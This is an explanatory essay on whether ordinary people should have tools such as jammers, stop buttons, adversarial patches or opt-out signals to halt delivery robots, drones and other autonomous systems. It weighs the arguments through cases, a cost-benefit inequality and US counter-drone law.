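# Should ordinary citizens hold tools to stop or disable autonomous systems?

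## What tools could the public use to stop an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for long stretches without a person directing each step. Examples include delivery robots, drones, robotaxis and AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example on websites). The operator, the person or company that deploys the system and answers for it, normally holds the controls. People who encounter the system on a sidewalk or on their own website usually have no control over it. Some tools could still stop it, but some are illegal, some exist mostly as proposals, and some work only if the operator wants them to.

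In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh while a knee-high delivery robot sat motionless on the curb cut, the small ramp between the street and the sidewalk. Ackerman wrote in CityLab (2019) that the robot stayed there as the walk signal ran out, and that the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She got out by forcing her chair up the curb beside the ramp, which jolts painfully and can leave a chair stuck halfway. "There is nothing I can do in the moment," she tweeted, as the Pittsburgh City Paper reported.

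The university suspended the robots. Their operator, Starship Technologies, apologized and blamed a mapping issue. It withdrew the apology a day later after reviewing the robot's video, which it said showed Ackerman going past without stopping. Starship told The Spoon, a food-technology site, that the footage confirmed she could get onto the sidewalk. Ackerman never denied that she reached the sidewalk, but she and Starship disagree about what it took for her to get there.

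Tools that the public could use to stop a robot fall into four kinds according to how they work: force and interference, deception, command, and request. A kill switch, which shuts down a whole system or fleet and is usually controlled by its developer or a government, is an alternative to all four. The important differences between tools are whether the target has to cooperate, whether the effect is reversible, who else is affected, and how selective the tool is, meaning how well it stops the harmful system while leaving harmless ones alone.

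### Force and interference

A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out the radio signals a device depends on. Its appeal is that it requires no cooperation from the target. It would probably have made the curb cut incident worse, because the robot had already stopped and the best hope of moving it was a remote operator. Starship's staff can take over a stuck robot and drive it, according to The Spoon, and a jammer could cut that link. Serve Robotics, a competitor, lists network connectivity in an investor filing as one possible source of errors when its robots operate in public.

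The jammer could also have cut off Ackerman's phone. In its consumer FAQ, *GPS, Wi-Fi, and Cell Phone Jammers*, the FCC, the US radio regulator, warns that jamming "generally does not discriminate between desirable and undesirable communications", and that even a carefully aimed jammer can interfere outside its intended zone. It gives the example of an accountant who ran a small, cheap jammer in his office to get some quiet during tax season and disrupted a nearby fire department's communications. The interference ends when someone switches the jammer off, but a failed emergency call may have done lasting harm by then. US federal law bars private individuals from using jammers against drones or anything else, and the FCC (2020) recognizes no exemption for a home, a business or a vehicle.

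People can also disable a robot physically, and some have. *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews about sidewalk robots with 15 people with mobility disabilities. One wheelchair user said he might "knock it over" if a robot were in his way. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* cites 2025 city records that list three Serve robots somebody flipped in December, one of them during a delivery, and a robot from another company, Coco, found in a canal in July. A BBC article carried by MyJoyOnline says there have been reports of vandalism against Uber Eats robots in Sheffield, England.

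Force of this sort is very selective, since it affects one machine and leaves every phone on the street working. It is reversible only if nothing breaks, and the loss falls on the operator and the customer waiting for the delivery. It also takes strength, which the people with the best reason to use it often lack. Han and colleagues note that Pennsylvania allows sidewalk robots to weigh 500 pounds unloaded. A robot lying on its side on a curb cut also still blocks the curb cut.

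### Deception

An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern designed to make an image-recognition system err. It needs no cooperation either, since it exploits a weakness in the target's software. But making a machine misread a scene doesn't reliably control what it does next. A robot might halt, swerve, or carry on as if nothing were there. Carrying on could endanger pedestrians, because a robot avoids people only when its sensors detect them. A patch also offers no dependable way to move a robot already parked on a ramp.

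Patches are also poor at singling out one target, though in a different way from jamming. A patch can affect any camera system that has the same weakness and has the patch in view, including one in a passing car with uninvolved passengers. Removing the patch ends the effect but does not undo any collision it has already caused.

### Command

A stop command is a button, gesture, signal or message that a system is built to respond to by halting. The manufacturer must cooperate by building it into the robot, but after that the operator has no say over each use.

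Japan requires small remotely operated delivery robots to carry an emergency stop button, under traffic rules in force since April 2023. According to the economy ministry's outline of the rules, *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, people must be able to press the button easily from the front or the rear, and it must stand out in color from its surroundings and stop the motor at once. A press affects only the robot in front of the person, the operator can restart it, and a mistaken press usually results in a late delivery. This looks like the best tool so far on all four measures.

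It would have done nothing for Ackerman, whose robot had already stopped. Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer, similarly describes a robot that halted about a foot from her guide dog's nose and stayed there (Girma, 2020). Three of the people Han and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a robot that halts to let a wheelchair pass may block its path, and that steering around the robot in a manual chair takes real effort. Participants wanted a button or voice command to make the robot leave the sidewalk. For breakdowns, two wanted a direct line to the operator and, in case nobody answered, instructions from the robot on how to disable it temporarily and move it aside. The Japanese rules provide for moving a robot as well as stopping it, but they give that power to the police.

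The design of the control also matters. One participant doubted that voice recognition would work with accents. Another preferred taller robots because she could reach the top of one.

Everybody also has a crude way to stop a delivery robot, which is to stand in front of it, because the robots halt for people. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired communications professor, made a habit of holding up delivery robots in Philadelphia for a few minutes at a time. On October 14, 2026, police ordered her to move and arrested her for disorderly conduct when she refused (Wilkins, 2026, *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*). Her complaint was that the robots take work from human couriers, not that this one was driving badly.

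### Request

An opt-out signal is a published request that automated systems stay away from something or not use it. It works only if the systems comply. The best-known example is robots.txt, a file in which website owners ask web crawlers to keep out. For a sidewalk robot, the nearest equivalent is a mark on the operator's map that puts a ramp off limits.

Starship seems to have had a rule roughly like this. Its spokesman first said that the robots should stop behind the curb cut and that this one had not because of the mapping issue. If that first explanation was right, the company already had the rule Ackerman would have requested, and the robot still sat on the ramp. Operators can do better than this. After two robots smashed into Chicago bus shelters within a week in March 2026, one company immediately began changing how its robots behave near shelters, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery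 robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

People can make a request as selective as they like and withdraw it at any time, and it puts almost no burden on bystanders. But it depends on goodwill, and it has to be in place before the robot arrives. Complaints also come too late. Popular Science reported that Chicago's 311 line for city services now has a category for delivery robots. Complaints made there may well change where robots go next month, but they don't help someone sitting in traffic. The same article describes a local politician's temporary ban on the robots in his ward. A ban gives the request legal force, so it no longer depends on the operator's goodwill alone.

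### Halting is not always safe

A stopped robot can itself be a hazard, as the Pittsburgh ramp shows, and the risk grows with the number of robots. In late summer 2026, several Coco robots left their Chicago station, rerouted at the same time and clogged a sidewalk (ABC7 San Francisco, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Halting them all there would have prolonged the blockage.

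Stopping a faster machine can be much more dangerous. A drone with several rotors stays up only while they turn, so cutting its power drops it on whatever is underneath. If it loses only its radio link, it may hover, land or fly back to its starting point, depending on how its maker set it up, and a person on the ground generally cannot tell which it will do. A car that stops in a freeway lane endangers its passengers and the drivers behind it. Stopping on the shoulder is safer, but the car needs several seconds of working sensors and steering to get there.

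A strong advantage of stop commands is that they leave the system in working order, so it can look for a safe place to halt if its designers gave it that ability. Jamming, force and deception may impair the abilities it needs to do this. The Japanese button, which cuts the motor immediately, suits a robot that cannot exceed 6 kilometers an hour but would be reckless for a vehicle on a freeway.

### When does a right to stop do more good than harm?

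Any tool that many people hold will sometimes stop the wrong thing. Call a stop that was not warranted, whether by mistake or by malice, a false stop. Suppose that a share *p* of all uses is warranted and that each of these prevents harm worth *B*. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, consists of false stops, and each costs *C*. On average a use then gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so the right to stop pays when

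*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

or, after rearranging, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). Only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters.

Whether a public stop button prevents more harm than it causes depends on *p*, the share of presses that are warranted, *B*, the harm a warranted stop prevents, and *C*, the harm a false stop causes. For a slow delivery robot, *C* might be a tenth of *B*, so *p* must exceed one eleventh, or about 9%. If *B* is 100 and *C* is 10, then out of 100 presses, 10 warranted ones prevent 1,000 units of harm and 90 false ones cause 900, so the button is worth having even though nine presses in ten are wrong. For a car at freeway speed, *C* might be ten times *B*, which raises the threshold to ten elevenths, or about 91%. If *B* is 100 and *C* is 1,000, even 90 warranted presses out of 100 leave a net loss, because they prevent 9,000 units of harm and the other 10 cause 10,000.

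These numbers are illustrative, and real ones are hard to find. Policy Options reports that a five-day study on an Arizona campus in 2021 recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots, most of them the robots' fault. That suggests people would have had reasons to press a stop button, but it doesn't indicate how many would press one without a reason.

*B* must also be net of any harm the tool does to bystanders when its use is warranted. For a jammer that blocks emergency calls, that harm could push *B* below zero, and then no value of *p* is high enough. *B* is zero for a stop button pressed on a robot that is already blocking a ramp. *C* may not be constant either. Serve had 500 robots in Los Angeles by May 2026 (Fisher, 2026, *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*), and a tool that could halt many of them at once would do far more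 damage than one late lunch delivery. People will also disagree about which stops count toward *p*. Marvin would presumably count hers as warranted, while the operator would count every one as false.

The rule leaves out rights. If Ackerman is entitled to use the ramp, it seems odd that her claim should weaken because other people would press the button for fun, and an operator could make a similar argument about its property. The rule also leaves out deterrence. A company that expects the public to stop badly behaved robots has a reason to fix them first, and a count of presses would not include that benefit. But an easy stop may also attract people who would otherwise have left the robot alone, which would lower *p* once everyone has the tool.

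## Why might citizens need their own means of stopping machines?

Weighing *B* against *C* treats harm to an operator and harm to a pedestrian alike. Most arguments for public tools start by distinguishing the two, because the operator chose to put the machine on the street and the pedestrian had no say in it.

### People who never agreed

Someone who orders lunch by delivery robot accepts the company's terms of service. A passer-by who meets the same robot on a curb cut has not agreed to those terms. She has no account to close, so she can opt out only by taking another street.

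Brunton and Nissenbaum make a similar complaint about data collection in *The Fantasy of Opting Out*. They describe an ordinary city resident who leaves a trail of data all day through cameras in her hallway and the subway, her phone and her transit pass. She could in theory refuse all of this, but doing so would cut her off from many kinds of credit and insurance and leave her paying more for groceries. Refusing can even mean handing over more data. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Clearview AI, which gathers face images from the public internet so that its software can identify people. Anyone who wanted to opt out had to send the company an image of their government ID.

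But lack of consent doesn't by itself justify stopping a machine. People on a sidewalk haven't agreed to delivery vans or other people's dogs either, and if everything in a public place needed everyone's agreement, any one person could veto it. Elected bodies make the rules for shared spaces instead, and Pennsylvania now has a law that permits sidewalk robots. A person who dislikes that law has a reason to campaign against it, but it is less clear that she may disable a robot that complies with it. The argument from consent is stronger when no elected body has considered the machine, or when the machine does something its permit doesn't cover, such as blocking a ramp.

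### Resistance by the people affected

Even a company that means well can harm people it knows little about. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, put this point mathematically. Suppose that a system runs with settings θ and that *S*(θ) is the real benefit to society. The company can only work from its own estimate of *S*, and it picks the settings θ₁ that look best by that estimate. With an accurate estimate it would have picked θ₂. The cost of its ignorance is

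Δ*S* = *S*(θ₁) − *S*(θ₂)

which is negative when the company's choice leaves society worse off. For one class of benefit functions, and for small errors, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the estimate. An estimate that is twice as far off therefore does about four times the damage. The estimate is likely to be worst for people who aren't customers, since the company has little reason to measure what happens to them. Some companies may also know about the harm and profit from ignoring it.

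Kulynych and colleagues conclude that affected people need their own tools, which they call protective optimization technologies, or POTs. A POT works from outside the system, without the company's help. It changes what the system senses, or the surroundings it operates in, so that the system does less harm. If that fails, a POT may still shift the harm to where it does less damage, or provoke a countermeasure that makes the company's power visible.

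"POTs: Protective Optimization Technologies" lists 17 existing technologies and practices that could serve as POTs, including eyeglasses that defeat face recognition and a service that helps job applicants get past automated screening. Only one of the 17, an artist's ground markings that trap self-driving cars, would stop a machine in the street. Most of the others change what a system decides or what it can learn about people.

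One of their two worked examples concerns Leonia, New Jersey, a town beside a bridge into New York City. Waze, a navigation app, sent so many drivers through Leonia at rush hour that the town briefly closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues asked which streets the town could slow down instead, for example with speed bumps or lower speed limits, so that the app would stop recommending the route. Let *T* be the time a driver needs on the highway, *t*(*r*) the time on a route *r* through town, and *c*(*s*) the cost of slowing a street *s*. The town then has to

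minimize the sum of *c*(*s*) over the streets it slows, subject to *t*(*r*) ≥ *T* for every route *r* through town.

In a model of Leonia by Kulynych and colleagues, through traffic arrives once the highway slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town can make each street up to 25% slower, it keeps the traffic out until the highway slows to 26 miles per hour. If it can make them 75% slower, it keeps the traffic out until the highway slows to 19. This also slows residents' own trips, and Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that the cars would probably go through another town.

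Their other example is a simulated bank that uses a model to decide on loans. A group of volunteers takes out and repays ten chosen loans, equal to 1.25% of the data behind the model. After the bank retrains its model on the new data, it wrongly refuses nine fewer applicants with little money in their accounts, but it also approves more people who can't repay. Kulynych and colleagues question whether more lending would help poor applicants in the long run, because the terms may strip them of what they own.

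Leonia's tool would belong to an elected town government, which has some reason to weigh residents' slower trips against the traffic. Ten borrowers have no such reason to weigh the bank's losses, and neither do other private citizens who stop a machine, because the harm falls on someone else.

### Obfuscation

Obfuscation means adding confusing or misleading information to make surveillance less effective. Pilots in the Second World War did this with chaff, which filled enemy radar screens with false signals. Nissenbaum helped develop TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides a person's real searches among fake ones. She explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight* that Google was logging everyone's searches and she had no way to tell it not to.

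Brunton called obfuscation a "weapon of the weak" in the same interview. The phrase comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how Malaysian peasants resisted through many small acts of defiance. Brunton and Nissenbaum don't expect too much of obfuscation. Their emblem is a spider that fills its web with decoys of itself, which gives it a second or two to escape when a wasp strikes.

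In *Obfuscation*, Brunton and Nissenbaum defend obfuscation with two ideas from political philosophy. The first is John Rawls's argument that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its worst-off members. Brunton and Nissenbaum count people who are under surveillance and can't set its terms among the less well-off, and conclude that they should be free to obfuscate within ethical limits, even if this somewhat disadvantages those with more knowledge and power. The second is Philip Pettit's argument that a person is unfree while somebody else can interfere with her at will, even if they never do. *Remain in light*, a review of the book in *Radical Philosophy*, suggests that Pettit's idea may be the more insightful defense.

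Pettit's idea also applies more easily to the sidewalk than Rawls's principle does. A pedestrian who needs a company's goodwill to get past its robots is under the company's power even on days when the robots don't get in the way. Applying Rawls's principle requires deciding who is worst off, and that may be the customer, since someone who can't leave the house may depend on the delivery that a passer-by interrupts.

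According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* in Issues in Science and Technology, Brunton and Nissenbaum answer four ethical objections to obfuscation: that it is dishonest, wastes resources, free-rides on other people and pollutes data. They concede that it is dishonest but argue that a legitimate purpose can justify the dishonesty.

In *Privacy's Trust Gap* (2017), law professors Richards and Hartzog raise an objection to obfuscation that is harder to answer. Obfuscation is a form of self-help, which means protecting one's own rights directly instead of going to the police or a court. They argue that self-help leaves protection to the people with the least power, who often can't even obfuscate without help from software designers and others they have to trust. They add that the false data damages trust between users and companies that might otherwise have cooperated. They call the result a war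 "we cannot win" and would rather have regulation.

They do accept that obfuscation can help people who have no other options, and Brunton and Nissenbaum don't present it as a complete solution. So the two pairs are closer than the talk of revolution and war suggests, and much of their remaining disagreement is about how much the law can do. But neither pair is writing about moving machines. A fake search makes a profile less accurate, while false information may make a vehicle hit someone, so the case for deceiving a vehicle has to be much stronger.

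### Attacks that protect civil liberties

Security engineers usually call anyone who interferes with a machine-learning system an attacker, but Albert and colleagues argue that this person may be a pro-democracy protester or an academic checking whether the training data represents everyone. They quote a 2019 announcement by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived", and ask who would be deceiving it.

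Three kinds of attack could serve the people whom a system judges or watches. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which could help someone find out whether she can sue a face recognition company for using her photograph. Model inversion extracts hidden information from a model and might show that a lender's decisions depend on race or gender. Adversarial examples, which include adversarial patches, could let a photographer publish pictures of a protest without exposing everyone in them to face recognition. Membership inference and model inversion produce evidence, so they could help courts instead of bypassing them.

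Albert and colleagues acknowledge that a face recognition system can't tell whether a masked person is a protester or a bank robber, so a tool that hides one will also hide the other. Resistance may also make surveillance worse. In a scenario they sketch, protesters cover their faces, and the state improves its software to see past the masks. The protesters turn to patterned clothing and then to special eyeglasses, until the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues admit that this may seem far-fetched, but if it did happen, people who never protested would also have to live with the more intrusive system.

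Albert and colleagues address their recommendations to companies and engineers. For example, they say vendors should check their customers' human rights records and refuse to help authoritarian governments harden their systems against protesters. They concede that similar voluntary measures have struggled to prevent governments from abusing commercial spyware. Their suggestion that systems log attacks might even backfire, because the logs can also serve as a record of who resisted.

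The civil-liberties argument is strongest for tools that act only on the holder's own image. A shirt patterned to confuse recognition software, if it works outside a laboratory, hides its wearer and leaves the camera running for everyone else. The argument is weaker for stopping a vehicle, because that also affects the liberties of its passengers and the drivers behind it.

### Defensive acceleration

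Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, worries about concentrated power of every kind. In a 2024 podcast interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he said he takes seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that it will lead to a totalitarian world government. Putting one powerful organization in charge of AI might prevent human extinction but also create a dictatorship nobody could escape.

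Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues for defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power out. He argues that democracy thrives where defense is easy, and he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest where it is hard. He also thinks central authorities are often a source of danger themselves, so he doesn't want people's safety to depend on having the right ones in charge.

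The technologies Buterin has in mind include pocket air testers that detect viruses, vaccines that medical facilities anywhere could make from open instructions, and better computer security. In *Vitalik*, an essay on the balance of power that ChainCatcher published in translation, Buterin (2026) adds that such technologies should be open to everyone, because people who feel safe have less reason to want a strong central authority. He also supports tools that connect to a company's product without its permission, such as an independent app for a social network or a browser extension that filters out AI-generated posts. These are the closest he comes to a public tool for use against automated systems. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a similar aim under the name "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety without taking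 away individual freedom.

Buterin would begin with liability, so that people could sue users, deployers and developers of AI for the damage it does. He would also consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. He does not propose in these essays that citizens should jam drones or stop robots.

If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90% to 99% for a year or two. One way to do this is to build industrial AI chips that keep running only if three major international bodies all sign an approval every week. A single approval would cover every chip, which would make it hard for a government to exempt its own military. Any one of the three bodies could also halt all the chips by refusing to sign. Buterin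 restricts the idea to industrial hardware partly because he doesn't want kill switches in consumer laptops. Institutions would therefore control his strongest measure, and the public would be protected by having their own machines exempted from it.

Buterin's d/acc favors tools that work better for protecting than for destroying, so whether it supports public stopping tools depends on what counts as defense. A jammer fails that test because it can block an emergency call as easily as a drone's signal. An emergency stop button on a slow robot probably passes. Pedestrians and passengers may disagree about faster vehicles, because a stop that protects a pedestrian may feel like an attack to the passenger.

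*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a LessWrong post, questions whether defense can keep up with attack. The post points out that it has always been easier to blow up a place than to keep it in order, and suggests that a small lead in intelligence may bring a very large advantage in attack. If that is right, giving everyone tools also arms the few who want to do damage. Buterin accepts this danger and proposes developing defensive technology as fast as offensive technology, but nobody has shown that this will work.

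### The case against public tools

Political philosophers have long objected to people enforcing their own rights. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people are poor judges in their own cases, and Max Weber defined the state in 1919 by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. On this view, somebody who topples a robot makes the complaint, decides it and enforces the decision without giving the operator a hearing. This is a serious objection to jamming or kicking robots, but it hardly applies to a button that the manufacturer installed for the public, because pressing it isn't force. Legal systems also make some exceptions for force used in emergencies when help could not arrive in time.

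Vigilantism is a related worry. Buterin's 2026 essay lists the mob, with big government and big business, among the powers many people fear. If stopping machines became a normal way to express disapproval, unpopular people would probably suffer most. A tool that lets a wheelchair user clear a ramp might also let hostile neighbors halt every delivery to a mosque or an abortion clinic. Someone with a remote device could do this without being seen, unlike Marvin, the retired professor who openly held up delivery robots in Philadelphia and faced arrest for it.

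Passers-by also know little about what a machine is doing. A drone over a garden may be filming the family or looking for a missing child. A robot that seems broken may be waiting for a gap in the traffic. Police officers have training and wear badges, so they can usually be held to account for a mistake, while a stranger who presses a button can walk away.

Tools for stopping machines may not reach the people who need them. Kulynych and colleagues warn that if several groups deploy protective optimization technologies (POTs) against one another, the group with the most knowledge and resources is likely to have the most effective ones. A delivery company may have more to gain from stopping a rival's robots than any pedestrian does, and it has more engineering skill. Giving everyone the same legal right would not remove that advantage. A large button that someone can reach from a wheelchair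 helps more, because using it takes no money and little skill.

The better-funded side also has an advantage over time. An operator can fix a weakness once and update its whole fleet, while each member of the public has to discover that their old tool no longer works and find a new one. Kulynych and colleagues see some value even in losing this arms race, because a company that works to defeat its critics' tools reveals what it is trying to protect. That may help a political campaign, but it doesn't help a person stuck in the road. The danger of an arms race comes mainly from tools that work against the operator's will. If the law requires a stop button, an operator that disables it is breaking the law, and inspectors can check whether the button works.

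### Are complaints, courts and elections enough?

Critics of letting citizens stop machines usually say that people should complain, sue or vote instead. A court hears the operator's side. A regulator can correct a whole fleet at once, which also helps people who lack the strength or confidence to confront a robot. Richards and Hartzog want rules that make companies trustworthy enough that nobody has to hide from them.

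People commonly answer that official channels act too late, but they mean different things by this. Ackerman needed help within seconds of the light turning green, which no court could have given her. Albert and colleagues describe a slower process, in which companies and governments deploy systems so fast and so widely that the people affected may be unable to opt out or to control them through democratic processes.

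A stop command can help in an emergency that lasts seconds, at least if the robot is moving. It does little about rapid deployment, because halting one robot for a minute doesn't affect the rest of the fleet. A moratorium, such as the temporary ban in one Chicago ward, would do more. In that case, at least, officials acted fast enough to affect deployment.

Public tools and official channels are also compatible. Japan's delivery robots have emergency buttons because the government requires them. A legislature that can't respond to each incident in time can decide in advance who may stop which machines and what happens to people who abuse that power. This answers much of the objection about the monopoly on force, since the state would be delegating a small part of its authority rather than losing it. Such a law doesn't help people whose legislature refuses to act or whose government is itself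 the operator. The protesters Albert and colleagues discuss are in that position, so advice to use the proper channels is close to useless to them.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

If nobody ever pressed a stop button by mistake or out of malice, and no bystander ever suffered, critics who worry about untrained users would have no objection left. Someone who believes that only the state may enforce rights against another person's property would still object to force, so their objection rests on a value. If every operator answered complaints within five seconds and always fixed the problem, people who want public tools for emergencies would mostly lose interest in them. A follower of Pettit would still want them, because pedestrians would still depend on the operator's goodwill.

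Several factual questions are open. One is what share of stops are false, which Japan's operators could estimate by reviewing presses of their robots' emergency buttons. Another is whether obfuscation damages trust, as Richards and Hartzog claim. Researchers could test this by comparing how companies and users behave where obfuscation is common and where it is rare. The results from Kulynych and colleagues are simulations, so they don't show how a real navigation company or bank would respond.

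Other disputes mix facts and values. How long a citizen should have to wait for a remedy depends partly on how quickly agencies respond, which is measurable, and partly on how much trouble she should have to accept from a machine she never agreed to. Marvin's protest also involves both. Economists could estimate how many couriers lose work to delivery robots, but that would not settle whether losing the work entitles anyone to block a robot's path.

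## May a private person jam or bring down a drone?

The rules on whether a passer-by may interfere with a sidewalk robot are still largely local and disputed. US federal law clearly prohibits a private person from jamming a drone, shooting it, catching it in flight or taking over its controls, whether a human or a computer is flying it. Until December 2025, the prohibition also applied to nearly every local police force.

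### The laws that protect a drone

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so 18 U.S.C. § 32, which Congress wrote to punish the sabotage of airplanes, also protects a hobbyist's quadcopter. Popular Science's *It Is A Federal Crime To Shoot Down A Drone, Says FAA* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, confirmed this reading. According to Security Magazine, the FAA applies the statute to drones of any size. A violation carries up to 20 years in prison. Some landowners have shot at drones above their property, with mixed results in court.

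Hacking into a drone to land it may be a more serious crime than shooting it down, though it is safer for anyone underneath. In *Federal Limits On Counter-Drone Options Need Updating*, Lee points to the Aircraft Piracy Act, which applies to anyone who seizes or exercises control of an aircraft with "wrongful intent" and carries a minimum sentence of 20 years. A homeowner who only wanted privacy could argue that her intent wasn't wrongful, but relying on that argument would be risky. Breaking into the drone's software may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

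Even capturing the signals that pass between a drone and its operator can be illegal. In a 2020 advisory, the Department of Justice and three other agencies distinguished this from sensing that a drone is there, for example with radar or a camera. Capturing signals may violate the Wiretap Act, which protects the content of communications, or the Pen/Trap Statute, which protects data about who is communicating with whom.

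Section 302(b) of the Communications Act bans making, importing, selling or operating a jammer, and section 333 bans willful interference with licensed radio communications, as the FCC explains. Selling a jammer is therefore illegal even if the buyer never uses it.

| What a private person does | Main federal law | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots, rams or otherwise disables a drone | Aircraft Sabotage Act (18 U.S.C. § 32) | Up to 20 years in prison |
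| Takes over its controls | Aircraft Piracy Act; Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | At least 20 years under the piracy law; varies under the computer law |
| Jams its radio link | Communications Act, sections 302(b) and 333 | Fines, loss of the jammer, up to a year in prison for a first offense |
| Captures its control signals | Wiretap Act; Pen/Trap Statute | Up to 5 years; up to 1 year |

Prosecutors rarely seek a sentence near the longest of these for a drone, but the FCC's fines can be large. In 2013 it announced fines of $144,000 and $125,000 against two companies that had used jammers at their own worksites. In 2016 it fined a Chinese manufacturer and online retailer $34.9 million for marketing 285 models of jammer to American customers.

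### What local police may now do

Congress gave the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security powers against drones in 2018. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on December 18, 2025, extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison agencies, until the end of 2031. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* now lets an agency track a drone, warn its operator, disrupt its signals, take control of it, confiscate it or, if necessary, destroy it with reasonable force. Congress exempted these agencies from the sabotage, piracy, computer-crime and surveillance laws in the table, and from a law that protects satellites, but all of these laws still apply to anyone else who does the same things.

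The powers apply only against a "credible threat" to people, facilities, large events, critical infrastructure or prisons. The two departments defined that phrase in an interim final rule, in force since July 1, 2026 and set out in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement*. A threat is credible if a reasonable person with the officer's training would conclude that the drone poses a risk that the officer can describe. Flying in a restricted zone, ignoring a warning or carrying an unusual attachment can all count. A history of drones at the same site is not enough without some sign that this particular drone is dangerous now. Officers should warn the operator first if they have the time and equipment. They must use the least disruptive method that works, and must not act if doing so would endanger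 the public more than the drone does.

Only officers with the right certificate may act against drones. An online course qualifies them to detect drones and warn operators. To disrupt or destroy a drone, they need a drone pilot's certificate and a two-week residential course at an FBI training center in Alabama, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Officers with only the online certificate may not interfere with a drone's flight, even in an emergency. A police chief can order a certified officer to stop, but nobody can order that officer to go ahead against his or her own judgment.

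Police may use only approved types of equipment. Six federal bodies keep a list of permitted categories and a list of specific products. Once the product list covers a category, police may use only the listed products in that category. Both lists are on an FBI portal for law enforcement, so the public can't look up what its police might be using. Agencies do have to tell the public that they may use counter-drone powers.

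For a planned operation, the agency normally files a notice 30 days ahead and a lawyer-reviewed plan at least 7 days ahead. It tells air traffic control within about five minutes of switching on a system that can disrupt or destroy drones, and reports to the federal government within 48 hours of acting. If it disrupts a lawful flight, damages property or hurts somebody, it must report that immediately. If human life is at imminent risk, the agency may act first and file its notices within two hours. An agency or officer that knowingly skips the federal coordination can be fined up to $100,000 per violation.

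In the earlier inequality, the training and the threat test are meant to raise *p*, the share of stops that are warranted, and the equipment lists and calls to air traffic control are meant to lower *C*, the harm a false stop causes. These measures are expensive, and no one knows yet whether they work, because agencies have had these powers for less than a year. The mandatory reports should eventually provide the first counts of how often trained people make mistakes.

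### The dispute over police jammers

The list of laws that Congress set aside doesn't include the Communications Act, so section 333 of that act still appeared to forbid police from jamming a drone that the SAFER SKIES Act allowed them to disrupt.

FCC staff tried to close the gap on July 2, 2026 with four measures, which the agency summarizes in *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*. One lets companies import approved jammers and market them to police before the devices have the usual FCC authorization. Another lets police transmit with approved systems anywhere in the country. Under the FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026), the permission to transmit lasts 180 days, so it expires in late December 2026 unless the agency renews it.

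The other two measures are interpretations of section 333. The section does not bind the federal government, and FCC staff reasoned that local police who jam under federal supervision are also exempt. The staff also concluded that a company may test a jammer on a drone if it controls both devices, holds an experimental authorization and disturbs nobody else. That conclusion does not cover a hobbyist who jams his own drone in his own garden without that authorization.

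CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC on August 3 to reconsider all four actions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) sets out its arguments. CTIA's main legal argument is that Congress could have exempted police from section 333 but did not, and that the government's immunity covers only those who act as its agents. CTIA seems to have a point, because under the interim rule a local agency that works alongside federal teams still "acts under its own certified authority", which doesn't sound much like an agent. On the other hand, few local police programs operate under such close federal supervision, and the FCC's staff relied heavily on that supervision.

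CTIA's practical worry is that jamming could disrupt other people's phones. It wants police to coordinate with the affected wireless companies before deploying a jammer, and it wants each operation to have a "stop buzzer", the radio-regulation term for a contact who can shut off the transmitter if it causes trouble. At a minimum, CTIA would start with a closely monitored pilot program. The reply period closed on September 29.

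If CTIA wins, even trained police officers may lose the right to jam drones. The outcome hardly matters to private citizens, because even if the FCC staff's reasoning stands, it relies on training, approved equipment and federal oversight, and a private person has none of these.

### Could private owners be next?

The interim rule bars private security firms from operating counter-drone equipment. An agency's contractors may maintain its equipment, but they may not operate it or decide what counts as a threat, and police who buy a complete counter-drone service from a company can lose their accreditation. The one exception is in the act's definition of a correctional agency, which the FCC quotes in its order and which includes private companies that run jails and prisons under contract. Employees of a private prison operator can apparently qualify, while guards at a privately owned power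 plant can't.

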